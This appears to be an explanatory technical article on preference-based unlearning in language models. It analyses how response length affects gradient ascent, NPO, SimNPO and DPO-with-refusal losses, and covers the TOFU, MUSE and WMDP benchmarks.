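# How response length and the amount of forget data affect preference-based unlearning in language models

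## How preference-based unlearning works and how it is scored

Machine unlearning removes chosen training data, or what a model learned from that data, from an existing model. For a large language model, this usually means a short extra round of training on the text it should forget. Preference-based unlearning methods borrow a loss function from the training that fits chatbots to human preferences, and treat the unwanted text as an answer that a human judge rejected. The best-known of these methods is negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024). A later variant, SimNPO, drops one part of the NPO loss and divides by the length of the response. Researchers still used NPO as a baseline in 2026, for example in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*.

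### Why remove data, and what to compare the result with

The first motive for unlearning was privacy. Language models memorize parts of their training text and can repeat a social security number, or answer questions about a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act, that person may ask for deletion. Lee, Huang and colleagues note in *MUSE* (2024) that the GDPR allows 30 days for this, so two requests a month apart need two separate rounds of unlearning. Copyright is another motive, with lawsuits filed against OpenAI and GitHub. A third is removing dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) that a model without the knowledge needed for a biological attack is safer than one that refuses to share it, since users can often get around a refusal.

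The one sure way to do all this is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch on what remains. Researchers call this exact unlearning, and it costs too much to repeat for every request. An early workaround split the training data into shards and trained a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion affected only some of the sub-models. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge this impractical for a large model that has already been trained. The remaining option is approximate unlearning, which adjusts the trained model. The retrained model is still the standard of comparison, so on test problems small enough to allow retraining, researchers train one and check how closely the unlearned model resembles it.

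This standard penalizes too much forgetting as well as too little. A model that never saw a person's biography will still answer a question about where they were born in fluent English, but with a made-up birthplace. If the unlearned model answers with a string of repeated words, it is easy to tell apart from that model, so the unlearning has failed. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, instead pursue "full removal", which means driving performance on the unwanted data as low as possible. They distinguish this from the "influence removal" that retraining achieves, but find that the two goals usually lead to similar outcomes.

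### The forget loss and the retain loss

Unlearning needs two sets of examples. The forget set $D_f$ holds the examples whose influence should go, and the retain set $D_r$ holds examples that the model should go on handling as before. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, the work that introduced SimNPO, write the task as a single minimization over the model's parameters $\theta$:

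$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives to the response given the prompt. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the retained material is protected. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is the interesting choice.

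A language model produces a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), so the probability of a whole response is a product of token probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y|x) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before token $t$. Suppose the model gives every token a probability of 0.8. A 10-token response then has a log-probability of about −2.2, and a 100-token response has one of about −22, although the model is equally sure of each token in both. Much of what follows about response length comes down to this sum.

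### Gradient ascent and why it collapses

The simplest forget loss takes the ordinary training loss and turns its sign around:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big]$$

Gradient ascent (GA) lowers the probability of the unwanted responses. It is named for increasing the loss that training decreased, and the idea is that this should roughly undo the training.

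GA's loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability goes to minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues ran GA on a test from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), built from questions about invented authors. The model's general abilities soon dropped to nothing, its resemblance to a retrained model improved briefly and then fell, and its answers turned into gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. When Fan and colleagues repeated the test with 5% of the invented authors to be forgotten, a combined score of the model's remaining abilities fell from 0.62 to 0.00.

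Zhang and colleagues explain the collapse using a toy classifier with one weight vector per label. If the model gives the label to be unlearned a probability $p$, the gradient of the GA loss for that label's weights is $(1-p)\,x$. Once the model has forgotten the example, $p$ is near zero and the gradient is near $x$. Each further step is therefore at least as big as the first, and the model keeps drifting away at a steady rate. Wang and colleagues start from the fact that the gradient of $\log p$ equals the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$. They argue that this division puts more and more emphasis on tokens the model has already unlearned. The two explanations are consistent because, under a softmax (the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities), the derivative of $p$ with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)$. Dividing by $p$ leaves $1-p$, which grows towards 1 as forgetting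 proceeds.

GA can still work if it stops in time, but the right time is hard to predict. Lee and colleagues describe one earlier experiment in which GA erased examples from a corpus of company emails with little damage, and another in which it badly damaged a model that was meant to unlearn toxic comments. When Zhang and colleagues used GA to make a model forget 1% of the invented authors, the best result came at the sixth gradient step, and results declined steeply after that. They found no pattern that would predict the best step in other cases.

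An obvious fix is to combine GA with ordinary training on the retain set, a method called gradient difference (GradDiff). Maini and colleagues draw one random retain example for every forget example, so the compute required still grows only with the size of the forget set. In the run by Fan and colleagues, GradDiff kept the combined ability score at 0.56, while GA alone reduced it to zero. However, the forget term still has no lower bound, and the retain term can only counteract it.

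### From DPO to NPO

NPO changes the forget term itself. Its starting point is *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the source of a loss (DPO) for training a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred, $y_w$, and one rejected, $y_l$. In the scaling that Zhang and colleagues use, which adds the factor $1/\beta$ to the original, it reads:

$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

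The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reference model $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, so each log-ratio measures how much more or less probable a response has become during training. The loss falls as the preferred response's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. The temperature parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly a given change in probability affects the loss.

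A forget set supplies rejected responses and no preferred ones. One can invent some. Maini and colleagues tried DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer and found it unstable and hard to optimize; models that Zhang and colleagues trained in this way also tended to plead ignorance on common-sense questions. A more recent method for reasoning models, *CiPO* (2026), pairs each unwanted answer with a counterfactual one. NPO leaves the preferred response out altogether. Strike the $y_w$ term from the DPO loss, put a 2 in place of the 1 in front, and the result is:

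$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

As the probability of the unwanted response goes to zero, this loss goes to zero too, and never below. The more telling comparison with GA is in the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{NPO} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[W_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big], \qquad W_\theta(x,y) = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y|x)^\beta + \pi_{ref}(y|x)^\beta}$$

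Everything except $W_\theta$ is the gradient of GA. The factor $W_\theta$ is the gradient weight, a single number for the whole response that scales the GA step. At the start of unlearning, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the two terms in the denominator are equal and the factor of 2 makes the weight exactly 1. The weight falls as the response becomes less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Lee and colleagues use, the weight is about 0.54 when the log-probability of a response has dropped by 10, and 0.24 after a drop of 20. After a drop of 50 it is 0.013, so the example barely changes the model.

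A larger $\beta$ makes the weight drop sooner, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stops slowing unlearning. Let $s$ be the log-ratio of the response, which makes its NPO loss $(2/\beta)\log(1+e^{\beta s})$. For small $\beta$, the logarithm is close to $\log 2 + \beta s/2$, and multiplying by $2/\beta$ gives $(2/\beta)\log 2 + s$. The first term is constant during training, and the second is the GA loss minus the fixed log-probability under the reference model. Zhang and colleagues prove that the NPO gradient becomes the GA gradient in this limit. They also prove, for a simple classifier, that NPO drifts from its starting point exponentially more slowly than GA.

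Fan and colleagues stress a weakness in this design. The weight starts at 1 for every example, so NPO begins as plain GA, and the weight slows unlearning only after the model has changed. They plotted the weights during the first pass over the forget set, with 5% of the authors to forget, and found that most were still close to 1. They think this explains why NPO damages much of the model's general ability early on.

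NPO's score also depends on $\lambda$, the weight of the retain loss. Zhang and colleagues raised this weight from 0 to 2 with 10% of the authors to forget. The model kept more of its abilities and, unexpectedly, also came to resemble the retrained model more closely on the forgotten authors. They guess that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts in it. Raising the weight beyond 2 made the forgetting worse again.

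### Three benchmarks and their scores

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared code base for unlearning research, lists TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three most cited and used benchmarks.

TOFU contains 200 author biographies that GPT-4 made up, with 20 question-answer pairs for each, or 4,000 in total. Because the authors are fictional, a model can only have learned about them from this data. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all 200 authors, then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. These three tasks are called Forget01, Forget05 and Forget10, and *CiPO* still reports results on all of them. The "retrained" model in TOFU is the same base model fine-tuned on only the remaining authors, which is feasible because it doesn't require repeating the pretraining.

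The central measurement is the truth ratio. For each question, GPT-4 rephrased the correct answer as $\tilde a$ and wrote five wrong answers $\hat a_i$ in the same mould, changing historical fiction to romance, for instance. The ratio compares how probable the model finds them:

$$R_{truth} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i|q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a|q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

A model that knows the fact gives a low value because it assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to the false ones. The exponents $1/|a|$ normalize each answer's probability for length, which the NPO loss does not do.

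Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A high p-value means the test found little evidence of a difference between the models. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, although the p-value also depends on the number of examples in the test. Comparing whole distributions matters because two models can have the same average truth ratio but very different distributions. In the Forget05 results of Fan and colleagues, the average truth ratio on the forget set was 0.49 before unlearning and 0.66 for both the retrained model and the model unlearned with GA, but GA's forget quality was only about 0.000000002.

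Model utility measures how well the model retains what it was not asked to forget. It combines the probability of the right answer, the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and a version of the truth ratio. Each is measured on three sets of questions, which cover real authors, facts about the world, and the invented authors outside the forget data. Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so a single value near zero brings the whole score close to zero.

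MUSE uses real text and works at a larger scale than TOFU. Its News task is to forget 0.8 million tokens of BBC articles, compared with 0.15 million tokens in TOFU's forget set. Its Books task is to forget the Harry Potter novels while keeping the information about them in a fan wiki. Lee and colleagues score verbatim memorization by giving the model the opening of a passage and measuring how much its continuation overlaps with the original. Knowledge memorization measures the same kind of overlap for answers to questions about the text, and should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set. Privacy leakage measures whether an outsider could tell that the text was in the training data. It is based on an attack that tries to separate the forget set from similar text the model never saw, and it compares the attack's success on the unlearned model with its success on a retrained one.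 The ideal score is zero. A large negative score means that traces of the text remain, and a large positive score means that the model assigns the text a suspiciously low probability.

These scores have to be read together. On News, Fan and colleagues report that the retrained model scores 20.75 out of 100 for verbatim memorization and 33.32 for knowledge memorization, so a score of zero overshoots the target. GA scored zero on both. Its privacy leakage of 20.14 was far closer to the ideal than NPO's 108.91, but its knowledge of the retain set was also zero, which makes the model useless. Word overlap is also a rough measure. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with access to a set of TOFU facts and 30 without, then checked whether various scores could separate the two groups. Given a random pair with one model from each group, the overlap score had a 0.79 probability of ranking them correctly,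 compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

WMDP has no retrained model, because its target is knowledge that ordinary models picked up somewhere in their original training. Li and colleagues assembled about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover topics close to hazardous information or leading up to it, so that the benchmark does not itself serve as a manual. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a typical recent setup, with papers and documents from the hazardous field as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. Success means low accuracy on WMDP (with four options, guessing yields 25%) and unchanged accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This is full removal as Wang and colleagues define it.

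Unlearning losses and metrics handle response length differently. The log-ratio in NPO's gradient weight is a sum over tokens, while TOFU's truth ratio uses per-token averages. Implementations also differ. Maini and colleagues average their GA loss over the tokens of each answer, and Dorna and colleagues point out that the TOFU and MUSE versions of NPO use different formulas.

NPO averages its loss over the forget set, so the formula has no separate term for the number of examples. That number may still affect how the loss behaves, because one pass over the 400 pairs of Forget10 involves ten times as many examples as one pass over the 40 pairs of Forget01, and all of them update the same weights.

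## What the loss functions imply about response length

NPO scores a response as a whole, so a 100-token answer enters the loss as the sum of its 100 token log-probabilities. A long response produces a larger gradient at the start of unlearning, but its gradient weight also falls sooner. The model therefore forgets short and long responses unequally, which is called length bias.

### Length in the NPO gradient

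Let $L$ be the number of tokens in a response and $m$ its average log-probability per token. The log-probability of the whole response is $Lm$, and its gradient is $L$ times the gradient of $m$. NPO multiplies this gradient by the weight $W_\theta$, so the product $W_\theta L$ determines how strongly one example pushes down $m$.

Now suppose that unlearning has lowered the log-probability of every token by $d$. The log-ratio between the model and the reference model is then $-Ld$, which makes the pull

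$$W_\theta L \;=\; \frac{2L}{1+e^{\beta L d}}$$

The $L$ in the numerator increases the gradient from long responses, but the $L$ in the exponent makes their weight fall sooner. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) notes that the NPO gradient vanishes once the log-ratio is very negative. Because the log-ratio sums over tokens, a long response reaches that point after a much smaller change in each token's log-probability than a short one. *SteadyThought* (2026) traces DPO's length sensitivity to the same accumulation of token-level terms.

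With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives these values for answers of 10 and 100 tokens:

| Drop in log-probability per token | Weight, 10 tokens | Pull, 10 tokens | Weight, 100 tokens | Pull, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.54 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 7.6 | 0.013 | 1.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 5.4 | 0.00009 | 0.009 |

A drop of 0.1 means each token has lost about 10% of its probability. By then the long answer's weight has nearly halved, but it still has almost six times as much influence as the short one. At a drop of 0.5, when each token has lost about 39%, the short answer has almost six times as much influence as the long one. The two have equal influence at a drop of about 0.31.

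For a given drop $d$, NPO pulls hardest on responses of about $1.28/(\beta d)$ tokens. With $\beta = 0.1$, that is 128 tokens at a drop of 0.1 and 26 at a drop of 0.5. The strongest pull therefore moves from long responses early in training to shorter ones later, as the drop grows.

Response length matters in DPO and NPO only once the model begins to change. Before unlearning, the log-ratio is zero for a response of any length because the reference model cancels any starting difference in log-probability. A more familiar explanation of length bias concerns raw log-probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that longer sequences have lower log-probabilities because they add up more negative terms.

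The pull is also an idealized measure. The gradient of a long response is a sum of token gradients, and its size grows in proportion to $L$ only if they all point the same way. If their directions were unrelated, it would grow with the square root of $L$. Dorna and colleagues also use the AdamW optimizer, which divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. This largely cancels a change that scales every gradient by the same factor, but not a difference between long and short responses in the same forget set.

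### How many steps NPO needs

Fan and colleagues argue that NPO forgets long responses in fewer steps than short ones. Their argument uses a toy model in which one parameter $\theta$ stands for the per-token log-probability of a response. They leave out the reference model, let training move $\theta$ continuously, and replace the denominator of the gradient weight with 1. Starting from $\theta = 0$, the parameter follows

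$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -2L\,e^{\beta L\theta}, \qquad \theta(t) = -\frac{1}{\beta L}\log\!\left(1+2\beta L^2 t\right)$$

The time needed to push the per-token probability down to some level $\varepsilon$ is then

$$t \;=\; \frac{(1/\varepsilon)^{\beta L}-1}{2\beta L^2} \;\approx\; \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{2L}$$

Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The time on the right-hand side falls as the response length $L$ grows, so at the same learning rate, a response ten times as long needs a tenth of the steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that NPO cannot unlearn short and long responses to the same extent at the same time.

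The approximation holds only if $\beta L$ is small, but Fan and colleagues state the weaker assumption $\beta \ll 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and 100 tokens, $\beta L$ is 10. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the level they use, the left-hand formula gives 0.51 and the approximation gives 0.0035, about 150 times less.

The calculation that follows is new here and does not come from Fan and colleagues. It uses their toy model but keeps the full gradient weight, denominator included. If $\theta$ measures the change from the reference model, nothing needs to be left out, and the time to halve the per-token probability is

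$$t_{1/2} \;=\; \frac{e^{v}+v-1}{2\beta L^2}, \qquad v = \beta L\log 2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this gives about 0.085 for 10 tokens, 0.050 for 30 tokens and 0.51 for 100 tokens. Going from 10 to 30 tokens speeds up forgetting, but by less than the threefold that the approximation predicts. At 100 tokens, forgetting takes six times as long as at 10. Forgetting is fastest at $L = 2/(\beta\log 2)$, or about 29 tokens, and a response of 57 tokens takes as long as one of 10. The claim that NPO forgets longer responses faster therefore does not hold for long texts.

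In the same model, the 100-token response still loses per-token probability faster at first, reaching a 10% loss about seven times as fast as the 10-token response. Its weight then drops sharply, and the 10-token response overtakes it when both have lost about 37%.

A larger $\beta$ moves the turning point to shorter responses. Fan and colleagues searched values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.2 for NPO on TOFU, which puts the fastest length between 58 tokens and 14. In a separate synthetic test, they used $\beta = 0.2$ with sequences of 20 and 5 tokens, so $\beta L$ was 4 and 1, neither of which is small. Under the approximation, the longer sequences should take a quarter of the time that the shorter ones take, but with the full weight they take about two-thirds of that time.

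The answer also depends on what counts as forgotten. Suppose the goal is to lower the log-probability of the whole response by a fixed amount $S$. The time in the toy model becomes

$$t_S \;=\; \frac{\beta S+e^{\beta S}-1}{2\beta L^2}$$

and longer responses always get there first, by a factor of $L^2$. A long response can lose a large amount of total log-probability while each of its tokens hardly changes. TOFU's truth ratio uses per-token averages, so halving the per-token probability is the closer match to what the benchmark scores. Someone who measured the probability of whole answers could look at the same training run and see the opposite length bias.

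These times describe an isolated response, but a real model shares parameters across examples, so forgetting one answer can weaken another. Real training also moves in discrete steps, and with an initial pull of 100, one large step could carry a long response far past the point where its weight nears zero. For responses of moderate length, the toy model agrees in direction with Fan and colleagues' results on TOFU, where NPO handled the longer half of the answers better. It does not support extending that finding to passages of several hundred tokens.

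### SimPO and the average log-probability

SimNPO takes its solution from ordinary preference training. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced DPO's reward for a response, $\beta$ times the log-ratio, with

$$r_{SimPO}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$$

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens is length normalization. The reference model is gone as well.

Meng and colleagues started from a mismatch between DPO training and generation. DPO trains on the log-ratio between the model's probabilities and a reference model's, whereas generation uses no reference model and roughly favours responses with a high average log-likelihood. After DPO training, their model gave the preferred response a higher average log-likelihood than the rejected one in only about half of the training pairs.

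Dropping the reference model and keeping the sum would have created a length problem. When the preferred response is the longer one, training would have to inflate its token probabilities to offset its lower sum. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, their model became biased towards longer, lower-quality text. The full loss compares two averages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SimPO}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_{SimPO}(x,y_w)-r_{SimPO}(x,y_l)-\gamma\big)\Big]$$

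The constant $\gamma$ is a target margin by which the preferred response should outscore the rejected one. Meng and colleagues found that $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5 worked well.

A loss can normalize for length and still keep the reference model, as *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does by dividing each response's log-ratio by its token count. An NPO loss built this way would have a pull of $2/(1+e^{\beta d})$, which does not depend on length. Its weight would still start at 1 for every example, so it would begin as plain gradient ascent, a weakness that Fan and colleagues criticize in NPO. Fixing that weakness would require a separate change to the loss.

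Normalization also serves a different purpose in unlearning. SimPO uses it when comparing two responses of different lengths within a pair. NPO has no pairs, so length instead affects how much each forget example contributes to the shared update.

### The SimNPO loss and gradient

Fan and colleagues put SimPO's reward in place of the log-ratio in NPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SimNPO}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

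Like NPO, this loss never goes below zero. With $\gamma = 0$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{SimNPO} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1+\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

The quantity $\pi_\theta(y|x)^{1/|y|}$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or $\bar p$ for short. The factor $1/|y|$ cancels the $L$ that comes from summing over tokens, and the pull on the per-token average becomes

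$$\frac{2\,\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}$$

Length no longer appears. Two responses with the same average token probability get the same pull, whether they have 10 tokens or 100.

The number of steps in the toy model no longer depends on length, for the same reason. If a response starts with $\bar p$ near 1, its per-token probability halves in a time of $(e^u+u-1)/(2\beta)$, where $u = \beta\log 2$. This result keeps the full weight and requires no assumption about $\beta L$, so Fan and colleagues' conclusion about SimNPO is better supported than their conclusion about NPO.

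They describe SimNPO as giving less optimization power to long responses, which they consider easier to forget. This description fits the factor $1/|y|$, which multiplies the gradient of the whole response. The average token has the same weight at every length, so a plot of this factor against length would slope downwards even if SimNPO treated all tokens alike. They also state that the factor stays below $2/|y|$. With $\gamma = 0$ the limit is $1/|y|$, because $\bar p$ cannot exceed 1.

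The argument that long responses are easier to unlearn rests on a tendency, reported by Meng and colleagues, for models to generate longer sequences of lower quality. This is weak support for a claim about TOFU, where the forget answers are training text rather than the model's own output. The original model gave the Forget05 answers a probability score of 0.99, so it can hardly have learned the long answers much less well than the short ones.

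SimNPO does weight responses differently if the model initially assigns some of them a lower probability per token. *LACUNA* (2026) emphasizes that the weight depends only on the current model's likelihood, not on a comparison with the reference model. With $\beta = 2.5$, a response whose average token has a probability of 0.8 starts with a weight of 0.73, while one at 0.3 starts with 0.09. If the long responses in a forget set were also the poorly learned ones, SimNPO would give them less weight because of their low probability, not their token count.

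### Why SimNPO needs a larger beta

The temperature parameter $\beta$ multiplies a sum over tokens in NPO and an average over tokens in SimNPO. An average log-probability is small in magnitude, and a small $\beta$ shrinks it further. Suppose a response's average token probability falls from 1 to 0.1, a large drop. With $\beta = 0.1$, SimNPO's gradient weight falls only from 1 to 0.89, so the loss behaves almost like gradient ascent. With $\beta = 2.5$, the weight falls to 0.006.

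For responses that the model has memorized almost perfectly, the two losses slow down at the same rate when SimNPO's $\beta$ equals NPO's $\beta$ times the response length. For a 25-token answer, an NPO value of 0.1 thus corresponds to a SimNPO value of 2.5. Fan and colleagues searched SimNPO values from 1.5 to 3.5 on Forget05 and from 2.5 to 5.5 on Forget10. Their synthetic test used a $\beta$ of 4 for SimNPO and 0.2 for NPO, which correspond at 20 tokens, the length of the longer sequences. The two losses therefore slowed down at the same rate on those sequences, but on the 5-token ones NPO's weight fell only a quarter as fast as SimNPO's.

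The rule is for comparing the losses, not for choosing $\beta$ for SimNPO. On MUSE, where the texts are much longer, Fan and colleagues searched only $\beta$ values from 0.5 to 1.0.

Dividing by length also shrinks the forget gradient relative to the retain gradient, so SimNPO should need a smaller retain weight $\lambda$ than NPO. On TOFU, Fan and colleagues searched $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1.5 for NPO and from 0.05 to 0.25 for SimNPO, which fits this expectation. Comparing the two losses with the same $\beta$ and $\lambda$ would mix the effect of length normalization with that of poor settings.

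As $\beta$ approaches zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each response's gradient divided by its length. Fan and colleagues call this limit, combined with a retain loss, weighted GradDiff. They found it had much better forget quality than GradDiff on Forget05, which suggests that length normalization helps even without a weight that falls during training.

### What the margin gamma does

With the margin included, the pull on the per-token average is $2\sigma(\beta\log\bar p+\gamma)$. With a positive $\gamma$, the response's probability must fall further before unlearning slows. For $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, the average token probability must be about a third lower than without the margin to give the same pull.

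The margin can also be read as a very simple reference model. Rearranging the loss gives a length-normalized NPO in which the reference assigns every token a probability of $e^{-\gamma/\beta}$. With $\gamma = 0$, this probability is 1 for any text, and *CALIBURN* (2026) calls the 1 in SimNPO's denominator a dummy reference. It objects that both NPO and SimNPO apply one weight to a whole sequence and compare against a reference that stays fixed during training. Losses that weight individual tokens avoid the single sequence weight.

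SimPO works best with a positive margin, but Fan and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0$ for SimNPO. In their tests on Forget05, increasing $\gamma$ at a fixed $\beta$ lowered model utility, and too large a $\gamma$ pushed forget quality towards zero. According to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a higher $\gamma$ makes SimNPO unlearn more strongly but reduces utility. The two accounts are compatible because forget quality also falls when a model forgets too much.

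*Unlearning That Lasts* makes the more general objection that SimNPO has no term to limit how far the model moves from its original state. In its experiments, models trained with SimNPO often drifted away from the reference model and lost much of their utility, even with a retain loss. On Forget05, however, Fan and colleagues found that the distance between the outputs of the original and unlearned models grew at a similar, roughly logarithmic rate for NPO and SimNPO.

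Meng and colleagues faced the same worry about SimPO. They credited its stability to a small learning rate, a preference dataset covering many domains and tasks, and the general robustness of language models. A forget set usually covers a narrow subject, so SimNPO usually lacks this variety of data and depends more on the retain loss and on stopping training in time.

### Short refusals and long answers in DPO

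DPO-style unlearning brings a second length into the loss, that of the preferred refusal, which is often much shorter than the answer to be forgotten. DPO adds up the log-ratio of each response separately. In the scaling used for DPO earlier, the gradient for one pair is

$$-\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is $\beta$ times the refusal's log-ratio minus $\beta$ times the answer's. The shared factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ starts at 0.5.

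For a refusal of 5 tokens and an answer of 50, the initial upward pull on the refusal's per-token average is 2.5 and the downward pull on the answer's is 25. If the log-probability of every answer token falls by 1 while the refusal does not change, then with $\beta = 0.1$, $\Delta$ is 5 and the shared factor drops to 0.0067, about 1/75 of its initial value. Training on this pair has almost stopped, and the model has not learned to refuse. With a 5-token answer, the same change per token would have left the factor at 0.38.

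The refusal's log-ratio can rise only so far, because its probability cannot exceed 1. If the refusal starts with a log-probability of −20, its log-ratio can rise by at most 20, while the answer's log-ratio can fall without limit. The loss therefore allows the model to stop giving the old answer without learning to refuse reliably.

One result on refusals fits this account, although it does not isolate length as the cause. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), researchers used DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ to teach an assistant to admit ignorance. The model sometimes failed to produce the full refusal, so they added an ordinary training loss on the preferred response, with a coefficient of 0.01. The model then produced the refusal accurately with one version of the training data but still failed occasionally with another, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered as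 well as the loss.

Chat training offers a closer test of the length mismatch. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) compares DPO on two parts of the same preference dataset. On a "long" subset, where the preferred responses were longer, DPO overestimated the rewards and performance fell. On a "short" subset, where they were not longer, DPO underestimated the rewards and training collapsed. SamPO, a variant that down-samples the token-level terms, avoided the collapse and raised the average benchmark score on the short subset by 9.2%. Refusals are extremely short preferred responses, but they are also much more uniform than the chat responses in this experiment.

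In normal chat training, the bias makes responses longer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO lengthened responses by 10% to 40%. A modified loss that reduces the influence of length produced responses 7.8% to 37.9% shorter than DPO's.

Normalizing each response by its own length would give the refusal and the answer equal pulls in the example above. *CiPO* does this with SimPO's paired loss, using a counterfactual response as the preferred one and the model's own earlier response as the rejected one. AltPO, which Dorna and colleagues include in their code base, instead makes the two responses more alike. It replaces the refusal with a plausible but different fact that the model generates, which can easily be about as long as the original answer. In *OpenUnlearning*, the formulas for both AltPO and DPO with refusals have a minus sign in front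 of the preferred response where DPO has a plus. This is probably a misprint, since it would train the model away from that response, so anyone implementing the losses from these formulas should check the signs.

TOFU's published refusal results cannot show whether the mismatch between refusal and answer lengths matters. *One of the inputs missing for DPO loss* (chrisliu298, 2024) reported that the benchmark's public DPO code crashed, and a developer replied that the paper's experiments had used the "idk" option instead. That option trains the model directly on refusals and never compares their length with that of answers.

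### Sums and averages in code

Implementations of NPO can treat length differently, depending on how they combine the token log-probabilities. Dorna and colleagues define NPO using the log-probability of the whole response, which is the sum over its tokens, and SimNPO using that sum divided by the response length $|y|$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the raw sum as standard for DPO and more common in production. It says length normalization reduces length gaming but can make a model worse at following instructions.

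The main variants behave as follows, where $d$ is again the drop in log-probability per token:

| Loss | How it combines tokens | Effect of length on the pull at the start | Effect of length on how fast the weight falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA, summed | Sum over the response | Grows with length | No weight |
| GA, averaged | Mean over the response | None | No weight |
| NPO | Sigmoid of the summed log-ratio | Grows with length | Falls faster for long responses |
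| NPO with an averaged log-ratio | Sigmoid of the mean log-ratio | None | None |
| SimNPO | Sigmoid of the mean log-probability | None | None |
| Token-wise NPO | Sigmoid for each token, then a mean over all forget tokens | Grows with length | None |

*Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) uses the token-wise version. Each token has its own log-ratio and weight, so the weight no longer falls toward zero early for a long response. If the loss is averaged over the pooled tokens of several responses, a response with ten times as many tokens still contributes ten times as many terms. "Averaged over tokens" can mean either this or an average within each response, and only the latter gives short and long responses equal influence.

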